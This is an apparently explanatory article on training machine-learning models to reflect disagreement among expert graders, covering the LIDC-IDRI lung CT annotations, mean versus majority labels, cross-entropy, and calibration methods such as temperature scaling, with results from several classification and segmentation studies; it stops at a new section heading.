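# Training a model's predicted uncertainty on disagreement among expert graders, and what matching the average label misses

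## What does it mean to train a model's uncertainty on expert disagreement?

Training a model's uncertainty on expert disagreement means using the differences between several experts' labels for the same example to teach the model how confident to be on that example. Suppose four radiologists examine a small patch from a lung CT scan. Two outline a nodule, a small rounded spot that may or may not be an early cancer, and the other two mark nothing. Standard training pipelines reduce these labels to a single answer, "nodule" or "no nodule", and discard the disagreement. A developer can instead train the model to reproduce the split, so that it outputs something near 50% for this patch and near 100% for a nodule that all four radiologists outline.

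The same choice comes up whenever several people label the same photograph, sentence or medical image. Papers call these people raters, annotators, observers or graders, which all mean the same thing.

Outlining a nodule is a segmentation task, in which the grader or model assigns a class to every pixel. Here the only classes are nodule and background, so each pixel gets a yes or a no. A radiologist answers yes for every pixel inside their outline and no for every pixel outside it, or no everywhere if they draw nothing. The complete set of answers for one image is a mask. Suppose the two outlines on the patch above overlap in the middle, but one is a little larger. Then two of the four radiologists say yes in the middle, one says yes in the thin rim that only the larger outline covers, and none say yes anywhere else.

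### The lung scans

Patches like this one come from the Lung Image Database Consortium and Image Database Resource Initiative (LIDC-IDRI), a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients. Four experienced thoracic radiologists read each scan in two rounds. In the first, they worked without seeing each other's marks. In the second, each radiologist saw the other three's anonymised marks and could keep or delete their own marks or add new ones. They did not have to agree, so the final data includes the disagreement that remained after the second round.

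Much of the disagreement remained after the second round. In *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007) followed the first 30 scans through both rounds. After the blind round, 71 lesions had been marked as nodules of 3 mm or more by at least one radiologist, and 24 of them by all four. After the second round, the figures were 59 and 27. Of the other 32 lesions, three were marked by three radiologists, 12 by two and 17 by one. The finished database, described in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011), contains 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, and all four did so for 928 of them (34.7%).

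Even splits are also fairly common. In *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016) used the 888 scans with sufficiently thin and regular slices. They counted 2,290 nodules marked by at least one radiologist, 1,602 by at least two, 1,186 by at least three and 777 by all four. Exactly two of the four radiologists therefore agreed on 416 nodules (1,602 minus 1,186), about 18% of the total.

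What "disagreement" means in LIDC-IDRI depends partly on how the masks were made. The radiologists outlined only nodules of at least 3 mm, and marked smaller nodules and other abnormalities with a single point. An empty mask can therefore come from a radiologist who saw nothing, one who judged a nodule too small to outline, or one who judged the abnormality not to be a nodule. Researchers add the empty masks themselves. *Probabilistic 3D segmentation for aleatoric uncertainty quantification in full 3D medical data*, a 2023 paper, describes filling in blanks until each of 2,651 nodules has four annotations, so the "four annotations per lesion" usually attributed to LIDC-IDRI can include blanks added by researchers.

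The frequencies a model learns also depend on which parts of the scans researchers select. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) uses patches of 180 × 180 pixels centred on places where at least one radiologist outlined a nodule. Up to three of the four masks for a patch can therefore be empty, but never all four. A model trained on these patches learns frequencies that are conditional on at least one radiologist having seen a nodule, which a radiologist opening a new scan can't assume.

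Finally, the Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the data, warns that the first reader in one scan's file may not be the first reader in another's. A developer therefore cannot use these files to model an individual radiologist's habits, and can only treat the four opinions on each lesion as interchangeable.

### Mean label, majority label and spread

For a yes/no question with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the mean label at a pixel is the fraction $p$ of graders who said yes. Many papers call it a soft label. The majority label is the answer that most graders gave, and it discards the disagreement. A two-two split has no majority, so a separate rule is needed. Setio and colleagues required three votes out of four for a nodule to count as real and set the other 1,104 aside as neither right nor wrong, which removed nearly half of everything that any radiologist had outlined.

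The spread is how much the graders' labels differ on one example. One measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For yes/no labels it takes a very simple form. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the average of the squared labels is the same as the average of the labels, and so

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[y^2] - (\mathbb{E}[y])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Another measure is the chance that two graders disagree. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, compute it as one minus the sum of the squared fractions for each possible label, which for a yes/no question works out at $2p(1-p)$, exactly twice the variance. With four graders only five results are possible:

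| Graders who say yes | Mean label $p$ | Majority label | Variance $p(1-p)$ | Chance that two draws disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | no | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | none | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | yes | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |

The last column allows the same grader to be drawn twice. When four graders split evenly, four of the six possible pairs of different graders disagree. Requiring two different graders therefore raises the chance of disagreement from one half to two thirds. With 50 graders, the difference would be negligible.

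When labels have an order, variance depends on how far apart the grades are, but the chance of disagreement doesn't. Raghu and colleagues worked with photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 (no diabetic eye disease) to 5 (the most advanced stage). If one doctor says 1 and another says 2, two random draws from their grades disagree half the time and the variance is 0.25. If the grades are 1 and 5, two draws still disagree half the time, but the variance is 4.

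Variance can't be computed directly for classes with no order, such as cat, dog and bird. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) therefore recodes one label with $K$ classes as $K$ yes/no labels, such as "is it a cat?" and "is it a dog?" *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) does the same and adds up the $K$ variances. The sum, $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, equals $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is again the chance of disagreement.

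### Cross-entropy and calibration

A model outputs a probability $q$ of yes at each pixel, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the targets. The standard loss for probabilities is cross-entropy. For a yes/no target $p$ it is

$$H(p,q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q = p$. On the two-two pixel, with natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 1.20 at $q = 0.9$ and 2.31 at $q = 0.99$, so a confident answer in either direction has a higher loss than an even one. The loss on this pixel never reaches zero. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) writes cross-entropy as the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the graders' labels, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures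 the gap between the graders' distribution and the model's and is zero only when the two are the same.

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so averaging the losses on four radiologists' separate labels gives the same result as computing one loss on their mean label. A model with a single output per pixel therefore gets the same target either way. The majority label gives a different target. Where three of four radiologists say yes, the mean-label loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability $q$ is 0.75, while the majority-label loss is $-\log q$ and keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1. A real network, with limited data and capacity, may not reach the minimum.

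Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: among all the cases to which a model gives 75%, the event should happen 75% of the time. When graders disagree the definition is incomplete until somebody says whose labels supply the frequencies. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, separate the two candidates. One is the majority label, which they call the voted label. The other is the label that a randomly chosen grader would give. In their formal version, a model is calibrated against the graders if

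$$\mathbb{P}(\tilde{Y} = \hat{c} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c,$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the class that the model ranks highest and $\tilde{Y}$ is a label drawn from the graders' distribution for that input.

A model can be well calibrated against the majority label and poorly calibrated against individual graders, or the reverse. Suppose three of four radiologists say yes at each of 1,000 pixels, and a model outputs 0.99 on all of them. The majority label is yes at all 1,000 pixels, so the model is off by one percentage point against the majority. A radiologist chosen at random for each pixel says yes about 750 times, so the model is off by 24 points against the graders. A model that outputs 0.75 on the same pixels is perfectly calibrated against the graders and off by 25 points against the majority.

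A calibrated model is not necessarily uncertain in the right places. If radiologists say yes at 5% of all pixels, a model that outputs 0.05 everywhere is calibrated but useless, because it gives every pixel the same uncertainty. Cross-entropy against the mean label is a stricter target, since it is minimized when the model's output for each input equals the fraction of graders who said yes.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

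A model can be unsure of a label for two reasons. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the part that remains when the model's parameters and any hidden variables are fixed. The patch may not contain enough information. Kohl and colleagues give the example of a scan that clearly shows a lesion but not whether it is cancer. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from not knowing which parameters or hidden variables are right. It shrinks as training data accumulate, and it should be large on images unlike any the model has seen.

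Researchers classify grader disagreement differently. Tao and colleagues call it "irreducible aleatoric uncertainty", while Singh and colleagues call much the same kind of disagreement "genuine epistemic uncertainty". Most papers treat it as data (aleatoric) uncertainty. In *Supervised Uncertainty Quantification for Segmentation with Multiple Annotations*, Hu, Worrall and colleagues (2019) go as far as to define data uncertainty as the variance among the graders' masks at each pixel. They do so because anyone with several annotations per image can compute this variance, whereas nobody can directly check an estimate of model uncertainty without observing the true model, which is impossible.

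To have any model uncertainty at all, a model must produce more than one answer for the same input. Some methods do this by switching off random parts of the network on each run, others by drawing a random hidden variable. Let $\theta$ stand for everything that varies from run to run, and $q_\theta$ for the probability of yes on one run. The total predictive variance is the variance of the label that comes out when every source of randomness is in play: first a draw of $\theta$, then a yes or a no with probability $q_\theta$. The law of total variance splits it into two parts. In words, the total variance is the average of the variances within each run plus the variance of the averages between runs. In symbols,

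$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta])}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

For a yes/no label, each run's variance is $q_\theta(1-q_\theta)$ and its average is $q_\theta$, so the right-hand side becomes $\mathbb{E}_\theta[q_\theta(1-q_\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(q_\theta)$. Suppose a model outputs 0.3 on half of its runs and 0.7 on the other half at the pixel where the radiologists split two-two. Each run has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the data uncertainty. The outputs lie 0.2 from their mean of 0.5, so the model uncertainty is 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.25, which is also the variance of the four radiologists' labels.

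### What the model can train on

Given four masks for a patch, a developer can extract three quite different things to use as a target.

The usual training target is the mean label. For a patch of 180 × 180 pixels, this is a grid of 32,400 fractions, and training lowers the cross-entropy at each one. On the opening patch, the fractions are 0.5 in the middle, 0.25 in the rim and 0 outside.

The developer can also compute the variance or the chance of disagreement from the graders' labels and train the model to predict that number, either for each pixel or for a whole image. Raghu and colleagues trained models to predict such a score for each retinal photograph, because a hospital deciding which patients need a second doctor's opinion cares more about the amount of disagreement than about the average grade.

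The target can instead be the full distribution of annotations, which gives the probability of each complete mask. The patch has $2^{32{,}400}$ possible masks, and the four radiologists put half of the probability on the empty one and a quarter on each of the two outlines. Sampled repeatedly, a model that matched this distribution would produce an empty mask about half the time and otherwise one whole, plausible outline. Kohl and colleagues built their model to do this.

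The mean label is by far the easiest of these to train on, since it needs only an ordinary segmentation network and loss. It also seems to determine the spread, because the spread at any one pixel, $p(1-p)$, depends only on $p$. Does a model that matches the mean label also get the spread and the distribution of whole masks right, or does a developer who wants those have to train for them directly?

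## Why does keeping the disagreement in the label improve calibration, and by how much?

A model trained on majority labels learns to output something near 0 or 1 wherever it can predict which side won the vote, even if the vote was close. It is therefore overconfident relative to individual graders' labels. Training on the mean label avoids this because the target reflects how close the vote was. In image and text classification, switching from majority labels to the graders' actual labels usually removes more than half of the calibration error. The gain in segmentation looks smaller, and developers can probably get most of it by adjusting the model after training.

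### A pixel with a 70/30 split

Suppose seven of ten graders say yes at a pixel, so that the mean label is 0.7 and the majority label is 1. The cross-entropy for a range of predictions, in natural logarithms, is:

| Predicted probability of yes | Loss against the mean label (0.7) | Loss against the majority label (1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
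| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 2.073 | 0.001 |

Moving from 0.7 to 0.99 more than doubles the loss against the mean label but cuts the loss against the majority label by 97%.

The minimum at 0.7 comes from how hard each label pushes. A network computes a score $z$ for the pixel, called a logit, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is simply $q - p$, where $p$ is the target. A yes label ($p = 1$) therefore pushes the logit up with strength $1 - q$, and a no label ($p = 0$) pushes it down with strength $q$. Seven yes labels and three no labels balance when

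$$7(1-q) = 3q, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.7.$$

At $q = 0.99$, the seven yes labels push the prediction up with a total strength of 0.07 and the three no labels push it down with 2.97, so training lowers the prediction. Majority voting discards the three no labels, so nothing pushes the prediction down.

Lux, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond scalar losses*, apply this balance to whole groups of pixels that a network cannot tell apart. If 70% of the pixels in such a group have a yes label, the network's shared prediction for the group settles at 0.7. One label per pixel is therefore enough, as long as similar pixels carry the labels of different graders. A majority vote at each pixel removes the disagreement, because similar pixels tend to have the same split among graders and so get the same label.

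Soft Dice, the other common loss in medical segmentation, has no such balance point. It is calculated over a whole image as 1 − 2 × (overlap of prediction and mask) / (size of prediction + size of mask). Suppose every grader outlines the core of a nodule, and 70% of them also include an equally large rim. If the model outputs 1 in the core, its expected loss is 0.135 when it outputs 0.7 in the rim and 0.100 when it outputs 1 there, so training pushes the rim's output to 1. Bertels, Robben and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias*, simulated a range of such cases and found that the best prediction for the uncertain region was always 0 or 1.

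That can bias estimates of volume. On 94 CT scans of stroke patients, a mid-sized network that Bertels and colleagues trained with soft Dice overestimated the damaged volume by 5.4 ml on average, while the same network trained with cross-entropy underestimated it by 0.9 ml. With larger networks, the bias mostly vanished on clear-cut tasks such as outlining a tooth on a dental X-ray. Soft Dice also gave better overlap with the experts' masks on the stroke scans. But developers can't expect the outputs of a network trained with soft Dice to match the graders' split, whichever labels they use.

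### Calibrating to the majority makes things worse

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by the model's confidence in its top class, compares each bin's average confidence with how often the top class matches the label, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The label is normally the majority label, so a model that matches the graders' split exactly counts as underconfident, as *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out.

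Tao and colleagues therefore also compute the ECE against the graders' labels, drawing 100 labels at random per example. Their first test is a toy problem with three clusters. Graders agree completely on the two outer clusters and split 70/30 on the middle one, where the majority label is always the 70% answer. They trained a small network on majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence. It divides all of the network's logits by a single number $T$, fitted on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them, without changing the top class.

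Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut the error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the graders' distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature of 0.62 made the network more confident. Two other standard methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, had similar errors against the graders' distribution, at 9.70% and 9.65%. Errors of this size are about what one would expect. A network that is certain of the majority answer throughout the middle cluster is 30 points too confident there, and if that cluster holds a third of the examples, the overall error is 10%.

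They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the temperature $T$ fitted to majority labels is too low. In a group of examples where a fraction $\pi$ of graders chose the majority answer and the model already gives that answer a probability above $\pi$, the majority-label loss still falls as the model grows more confident, so fitting to it lowers $T$. Fitting to the graders' distribution raises $T$ on the same examples, because that loss falls as the model's confidence drops towards $\pi$.

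This also happens with real graders. CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by about 51 people. For one network, fitting the temperature to the majority labels gave 2.03, and fitting it to the graders' distribution gave 3.18. If only two classes are plausible and the network starts at 99% confidence, dividing its logits by 2.03 lowers that to 91%, and dividing them by 3.18 lowers it to 81%.

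Tao and colleagues ran the same comparison on four datasets with two networks each. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged each of 3,113 sentence pairs on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two datasets are photographs of skin lesions. The table gives the error against the graders' labels, in percent, for one network on each dataset. The last column uses Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts a full matrix of numbers instead of a single temperature.

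| Dataset | No adjustment | Temperature, majority labels | Temperature, graders' distribution | Dirichlet, graders' distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.25 |
| ChaosNLI | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.57 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin, simulated graders) | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 8.35 |
| DermaMNIST (skin, simulated graders) | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 3.94 |

Across all eight networks, Dirichlet calibration fitted to the graders' distribution had 55–87% less error than temperature scaling fitted to majority labels. Both ends of that range come from the skin datasets, where Tao and colleagues simulated the graders from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one diagnosis with another. Every image with the same diagnosis therefore had the same chance of disagreement. On the two datasets with real graders, the range was 71–84%, which is the better figure to quote.

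The labels mattered more than the flexibility of the method. Dirichlet calibration, the more flexible method, did slightly worse than a single temperature when both were fitted to majority labels, on both CIFAR-10H (4.46% against 4.29%) and ChaosNLI (11.55% against 10.55%). After temperature scaling on majority labels, the gap between the model's confidence and the graders' support for its answer grew steadily with the amount of disagreement, as we would expect if the labels were the source of the remaining error.

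ECE makes these methods look a little better than they are, since it checks only the top class, averaged over a bin. On ChaosNLI, Dirichlet calibration to the graders lowered the cross-entropy against the full distribution from 0.886 to 0.839, which looks much smaller than the fall in ECE from 10.55% to 2.57%. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since the cross-entropy includes the entropy of the graders' labels.

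Calibrating to the graders' distribution can take as little as one label per example. When Tao and colleagues refitted the temperature using one randomly drawn label per example, the calibration error on CIFAR-10H was 1.53%, against 1.51% with all of the roughly 51 labels, and it stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the full-distribution result for all eight networks. This works because the temperature is a single number fitted to thousands of examples, so the randomness in individual labels averages out. The label must come from a randomly chosen grader, because using the majority label for each example produced the bad temperatures. Estimating how much graders disagree about a particular image takes far more graders.

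They also tried a version that uses no graders' labels. It measures the average probability the network gives to classes other than the majority class, spreads that share evenly over all the classes, and fits a temperature to the softened labels. On CIFAR-10H this reached 1.57%, nearly as good as the real distribution, but on one of the skin networks it barely helped (17.04% to 15.49%). Much of the gain in calibration can therefore come from flattening a model's probabilities by about the right amount overall, without using information about which examples people disagree on. This weakens the conclusions of studies that credit the gain to the graders' labels themselves.

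### Training on the mean label

Singh and colleagues at Microsoft compared training on the majority label with training on the full distribution of labels. They used three datasets: ChaosNLI, a hard subset of 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, and POPQUORN, in which about seven people rated the politeness of each of 3,700 texts. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on top of a large frozen pretrained network, once with each kind of label. They tuned the two versions separately and repeated the best configuration of each with ten random seeds.

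Training on the distribution of graders' labels lowered the KL divergence from that distribution by about 20% on average across three datasets, according to the paper's table. The divergence fell from 0.596 to 0.406 on the CIFAR-10H subset (32%), from 0.430 to 0.361 on POPQUORN (16%) and from 0.367 to 0.319 on ChaosNLI (13%). All three improvements were statistically significant. The paper reports the average reduction as 32%, but its table shows a reduction that large only on the CIFAR-10H subset.

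Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI but did not detectably change on the other two datasets. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the model was less certain on examples that divided people more, by correlating the entropy of its predictions with the entropy of the graders' labels. The correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI, from 0.353 to 0.493 on the CIFAR-10H subset, and by 24% on POPQUORN. Even after the increase, the ChaosNLI correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in human disagreement.

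*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* objects that studies of this kind lack an obvious control, label smoothing. Label smoothing moves the same share of probability from the majority class to the other classes in every example. It needs no extra graders, so if it worked as well, nobody would need to pay for them. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) provides part of the missing comparison. Training on full sets of graders' labels matched the label distribution clearly better than majority voting or label smoothing did. Breaking the link between each example and its own set of labels destroyed the performance, so the model was learning something about particular examples that uniform smoothing can't provide.

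A developer can train a network on the average of the graders' labels, or on individual graders' labels, which average out over the course of training. In theory the two methods have the same minimum, and in *Same Target, Different Basins* both reached a calibration error of 0.019, against 0.082 for majority voting. When there were only a few graders per example, training on individual labels gave lower cross-entropy than training on the average in all 12 comparisons.

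Accuracy gains may also come from correcting mistakes, because collecting several labels per example can produce a majority that differs from the original label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated this effect from that of recording disagreement, using images of handwritten digits. The study recruited 480 people, and about six of them labelled each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the others from Ambiguous-MNIST, a synthetic set in which a neural network blends two digits into one. The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the synthetic ones.

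They then trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new distributions, and measured accuracy against the new majority each time. The change from original to new majority labels shows the effect of correcting labels, and the change from new majority labels to distributions shows the effect of keeping the disagreement. On MNIST, correction changed accuracy by −0.9 to +1.7 percentage points, and keeping the disagreement added 0.9 to 4.9. On the synthetic digits, correction added 9 to 15 points on images the graders agreed about and 1 to 4 points on the rest, while keeping the disagreement added 4 to 7 points on both kinds. So where the original labels were bad, most of the accuracy gain on the images people agreed about came from correcting the labels. Comparing only the original labels with the distributions would have attributed that whole gain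 to soft labels.

The benefit to calibration was larger and came almost entirely from the images that people disagreed about. For the most capable of the three networks, KL divergence on the disputed MNIST images was 1.66 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on distributions. On the disputed synthetic digits, it was 0.91 and 0.48, respectively. The two kinds of training performed equally well on images with unanimous graders. Pavlovic and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple digits and small networks, and don't claim that the results carry over to medical images. Still, the pattern fits the 70/30 calculation, since the mean label and the majority label are the same when graders are unanimous.

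### The evidence from segmentation

In segmentation, the most direct test is *TwinTrack* (Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues, 2026), a system for outlining pancreatic tumours on CT scans. The edges of these tumours are hard to see, and experts often draw them differently. TwinTrack locates the pancreas with one network, then averages the outputs of three others that search that region in more detail. Kirscher and colleagues trained these networks in the ordinary way, without labels from several graders. They used the experts' disagreement only afterwards, to fit an adjustment on 40 scans, each outlined by five experts.

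The adjustment is isotonic regression. It sorts the voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) by the network's raw probability, splits them into 250 bins with equal numbers of voxels, and computes the mean label in each bin. It then fits the non-decreasing curve closest to those means. If the experts' tumour labels average 0.7 where the network outputs 0.95, the curve turns 0.95 into 0.7. This changes the probabilities but not the order of the voxels.

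Kirscher and colleagues compared this on 64 test scans with no adjustment, a curve fitted to one expert's labels, and the averaged outputs of five curves, one per expert. The overlap score compares the predicted probabilities with the mean label at several thresholds. The volume score compares the predicted tumour volume with the range of the experts' volumes, and the last five columns measure errors in how far the tumour wraps around each nearby blood vessel. Lower is better for everything except the overlap score, where higher is better.

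| Adjustment | Overlap | ECE | Volume score | Portal vein | Superior mesenteric vein | Aorta | Coeliac artery | Superior mesenteric artery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.553 | 0.0156 | 6,032 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 33.1 |
| One expert's labels | 0.300 | 0.0209 | 10,342 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Separate curves, averaged | 0.307 | 0.0209 | 9,860 | 34.2 | 42.3 | 7.3 | 17.9 | 25.9 |
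| Mean label | 0.569 | 0.0147 | 5,924 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 6.1 | 14.5 | 28.7 |

The mean label is best on seven of the eight measures, but its advantage over doing nothing is small and statistically significant on only three: the overlap, the ECE and the coeliac artery. The volume score did not improve significantly.

The small change in ECE, about 6%, probably understates the improvement in calibration, because most voxels are obvious background with a probability near zero, and they dominate the average. A plot of the mean label against the predicted probability, which gives more space to the uncertain voxels, shows the adjusted model much closer to the ideal line. The competition that supplied the test scans also computes the ECE against each expert separately and averages the five results. One probability can't match every expert when they mark tumour at different rates, so even a model that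 matched the mean label perfectly would score above zero.

The two middle rows of the table are hard to explain. Kirscher and colleagues justify the mean label with a short piece of algebra. Let $a_{b,i}$ be the fraction of voxels in bin $b$ that expert $i$ marks as tumour, $\bar a_b$ the average of these fractions over the $N$ experts, and $m_b$ the height of the curve. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (m_b - a_{b,i})^2 = N(m_b - \bar a_b)^2 + \text{constant},$$

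so one curve fitted to all the experts at once is the same as one fitted to the mean label. But very similar algebra applies to separate curves. If each expert's fractions rise from bin to bin, that expert's curve passes through them exactly, and the average of the five curves is $\bar a_b$ again. If the five fractions in a bin are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, both methods give 0.7. The methods can differ where an expert's fractions dip and the fitting has to smooth them out, but with bins this full the difference should be slight.

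The overlap was 0.307 for separate curves and 0.569 for the mean label, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The averaged curves have the same ECE as a single expert's curve to four decimal places, so the problem probably lies in something the expert-by-expert fits had in common, not in the averaging. Until the cause is known, the comparison with no adjustment is the one to rely on, and the two poor results are weak evidence for the mean label.

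*Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026), a small study, got a contrary result. Training separate detectors for each grader and then combining them gave better calibration than combining detectors that had each trained on a mixture of the graders' labels, and detection accuracy was no worse. The study had only two graders and few images, and it separated whole networks instead of just the final adjustment. Still, the result makes it less likely that keeping graders apart is harmful in itself.

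### An older result against averaging

Averaging the labels has not given the best calibration in every study. In *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty*, Lemay, Gros and colleagues (2022) compared combining several graders' masks into a single yes/no consensus with the STAPLE algorithm, averaging the masks, and picking one grader's mask at random in each pass through the data. They tried each method with a conventional set-up, which rounds the labels to 0 or 1 and trains with a Dice loss, and with SoftSeg, which keeps fractional labels and treats segmentation as regression. The data were 40 MRI scans of the spinal cord, with four graders each, and brain scans of 15 people with multiple sclerosis, with seven graders each.

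The choice between the conventional and SoftSeg set-ups affected calibration most. The conventional models had an average calibration error of 16.2% on the spinal cord and 20.4% on the brain lesions, compared with 2.9% and 2.4% for the SoftSeg models. The conventional models were nearly always overconfident. Among the SoftSeg models, those trained on averaged labels were the most underconfident. They blurred the edges of structures more than the graders' disagreement justified, and models trained with random sampling came closer to the mean label on both datasets.

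Part of the measured underconfidence comes from how calibration was checked. Lemay and colleagues used the yes/no STAPLE consensus as the reference, which makes a model that matches the graders' split look underconfident. But they also compared the total entropy of each prediction with that of the averaged labels, and the models trained on averages also slightly overestimated the disagreement by that measure, so SoftSeg was probably underconfident.

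The SoftSeg result is weaker evidence about cross-entropy, because SoftSeg uses a regression loss called Adaptive Wing and a different final layer from the usual one. Averaged and randomly sampled labels are different training targets under Adaptive Wing, whereas under cross-entropy any consistent difference between their results would have to come from noise in training or limited data. A developer who already uses SoftSeg has good reason to sample graders at random. For ordinary networks, the later results on classification support training on the graders' distribution, whether through averaged or randomly sampled labels.

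### Adjusting a finished model instead of retraining it

If a simple adjustment after training can fix calibration, a developer may not need to train on disagreement. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step, using Instagram comments that five people had rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five raters agreed on only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments.

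The Brier score here is the squared distance between the predicted distribution and the graders' distribution. Even a perfect model can't reach zero, because five labels are a small sample of what people think. Simulations gave a floor of 0.069. Each step's gain is reported as a share of the distance between the starting model's score and that floor.

| Model | Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
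|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| + temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| + larger map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| + 12-number map fitted to the graders' distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on the graders' distributions, then the same map | 0.137 | 70% |

Half of the gap closes without any information about disagreement, because the original model was badly overconfident even against the majority label. In the toy example of Tao and colleagues, a temperature fitted to majority labels did harm because the network started out underconfident against the majority, so the fit sharpened its predictions. Large networks are usually overconfident against any labels, so fitting to the majority moves them in the right direction but stops too early. On ChaosNLI, it cut the error from 27.8% to 10.6%, while a different temperature could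 have cut it to 3.2%.

Retraining added only 3 percentage points once the map was in place. Without the map, the retrained model scored 0.155, worse than the old model with the map. Fitted with only one label per comment, the 12-number map scored 0.146, almost the same as with all five. Tao and colleagues found much the same for a temperature.

The study also tested label smoothing as a control. Before any adjustment, smoothing scored 0.271, a variant that puts more of the probability on neighbouring severity levels scored 0.167, and training on the real distributions scored 0.155. After adjustment with the map, both kinds of smoothed labels scored 0.143 and the real distributions 0.137. The real distributions still did better, but by much less than a comparison with majority-label training without smoothing or adjustment would suggest.

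On two other datasets, the larger map was no better than a single temperature. For judgments of irony, a temperature fitted to majority labels closed 63% of the gap, and the map added nothing. For abusive messages to chatbots, the temperature closed 27% and the map 22%. Retraining added about 4 or 5 points over the temperature in both cases. Adjustment after training accounted for most of the improvement on all three datasets, but most of the gap remained for abusive messages.

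Bisharat and colleagues also found that better calibration overall can hide errors on particular kinds of comment. The models did worst on unanimous comments, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, against 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split three to two. Models trained on soft labels rarely give any label a probability near 1, and here their probabilities stayed lower even when all five people agreed. Some of this error is unavoidable. If 80% of people would call a comment moderate, five people chosen at random will all do so about a third of the time, and a model that correctly outputs 0.8 then looks underconfident.

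A model calibrated to the pooled graders isn't necessarily calibrated to each group of them. In the irony data, men and women reached different majority verdicts on 26% of the texts. A model trained on the label distributions matched both groups better than an adjusted majority-label model did, with Brier scores of 0.205 for men's labels and 0.244 for women's, compared with 0.212 and 0.249. The gap between the groups did not shrink, because a single model gives one answer per text and can't be right for both groups when they differ.

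Calibration also did not help find the contested comments. The model's own entropy scored 0.54 at detecting them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it stayed near chance after adjustment. Singh and colleagues found a clearer link between model uncertainty and human disagreement, probably in part because two of their three datasets had 50 or more labels per example, and five labels give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree. Adjustment after training is also limited because it uses only the network's output. If the network gives the same probabilities to a comment that everyone finds moderate and one that divides people evenly, the adjusted probabilities will be the same too.

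## If the mean label is matched, is the spread matched too?

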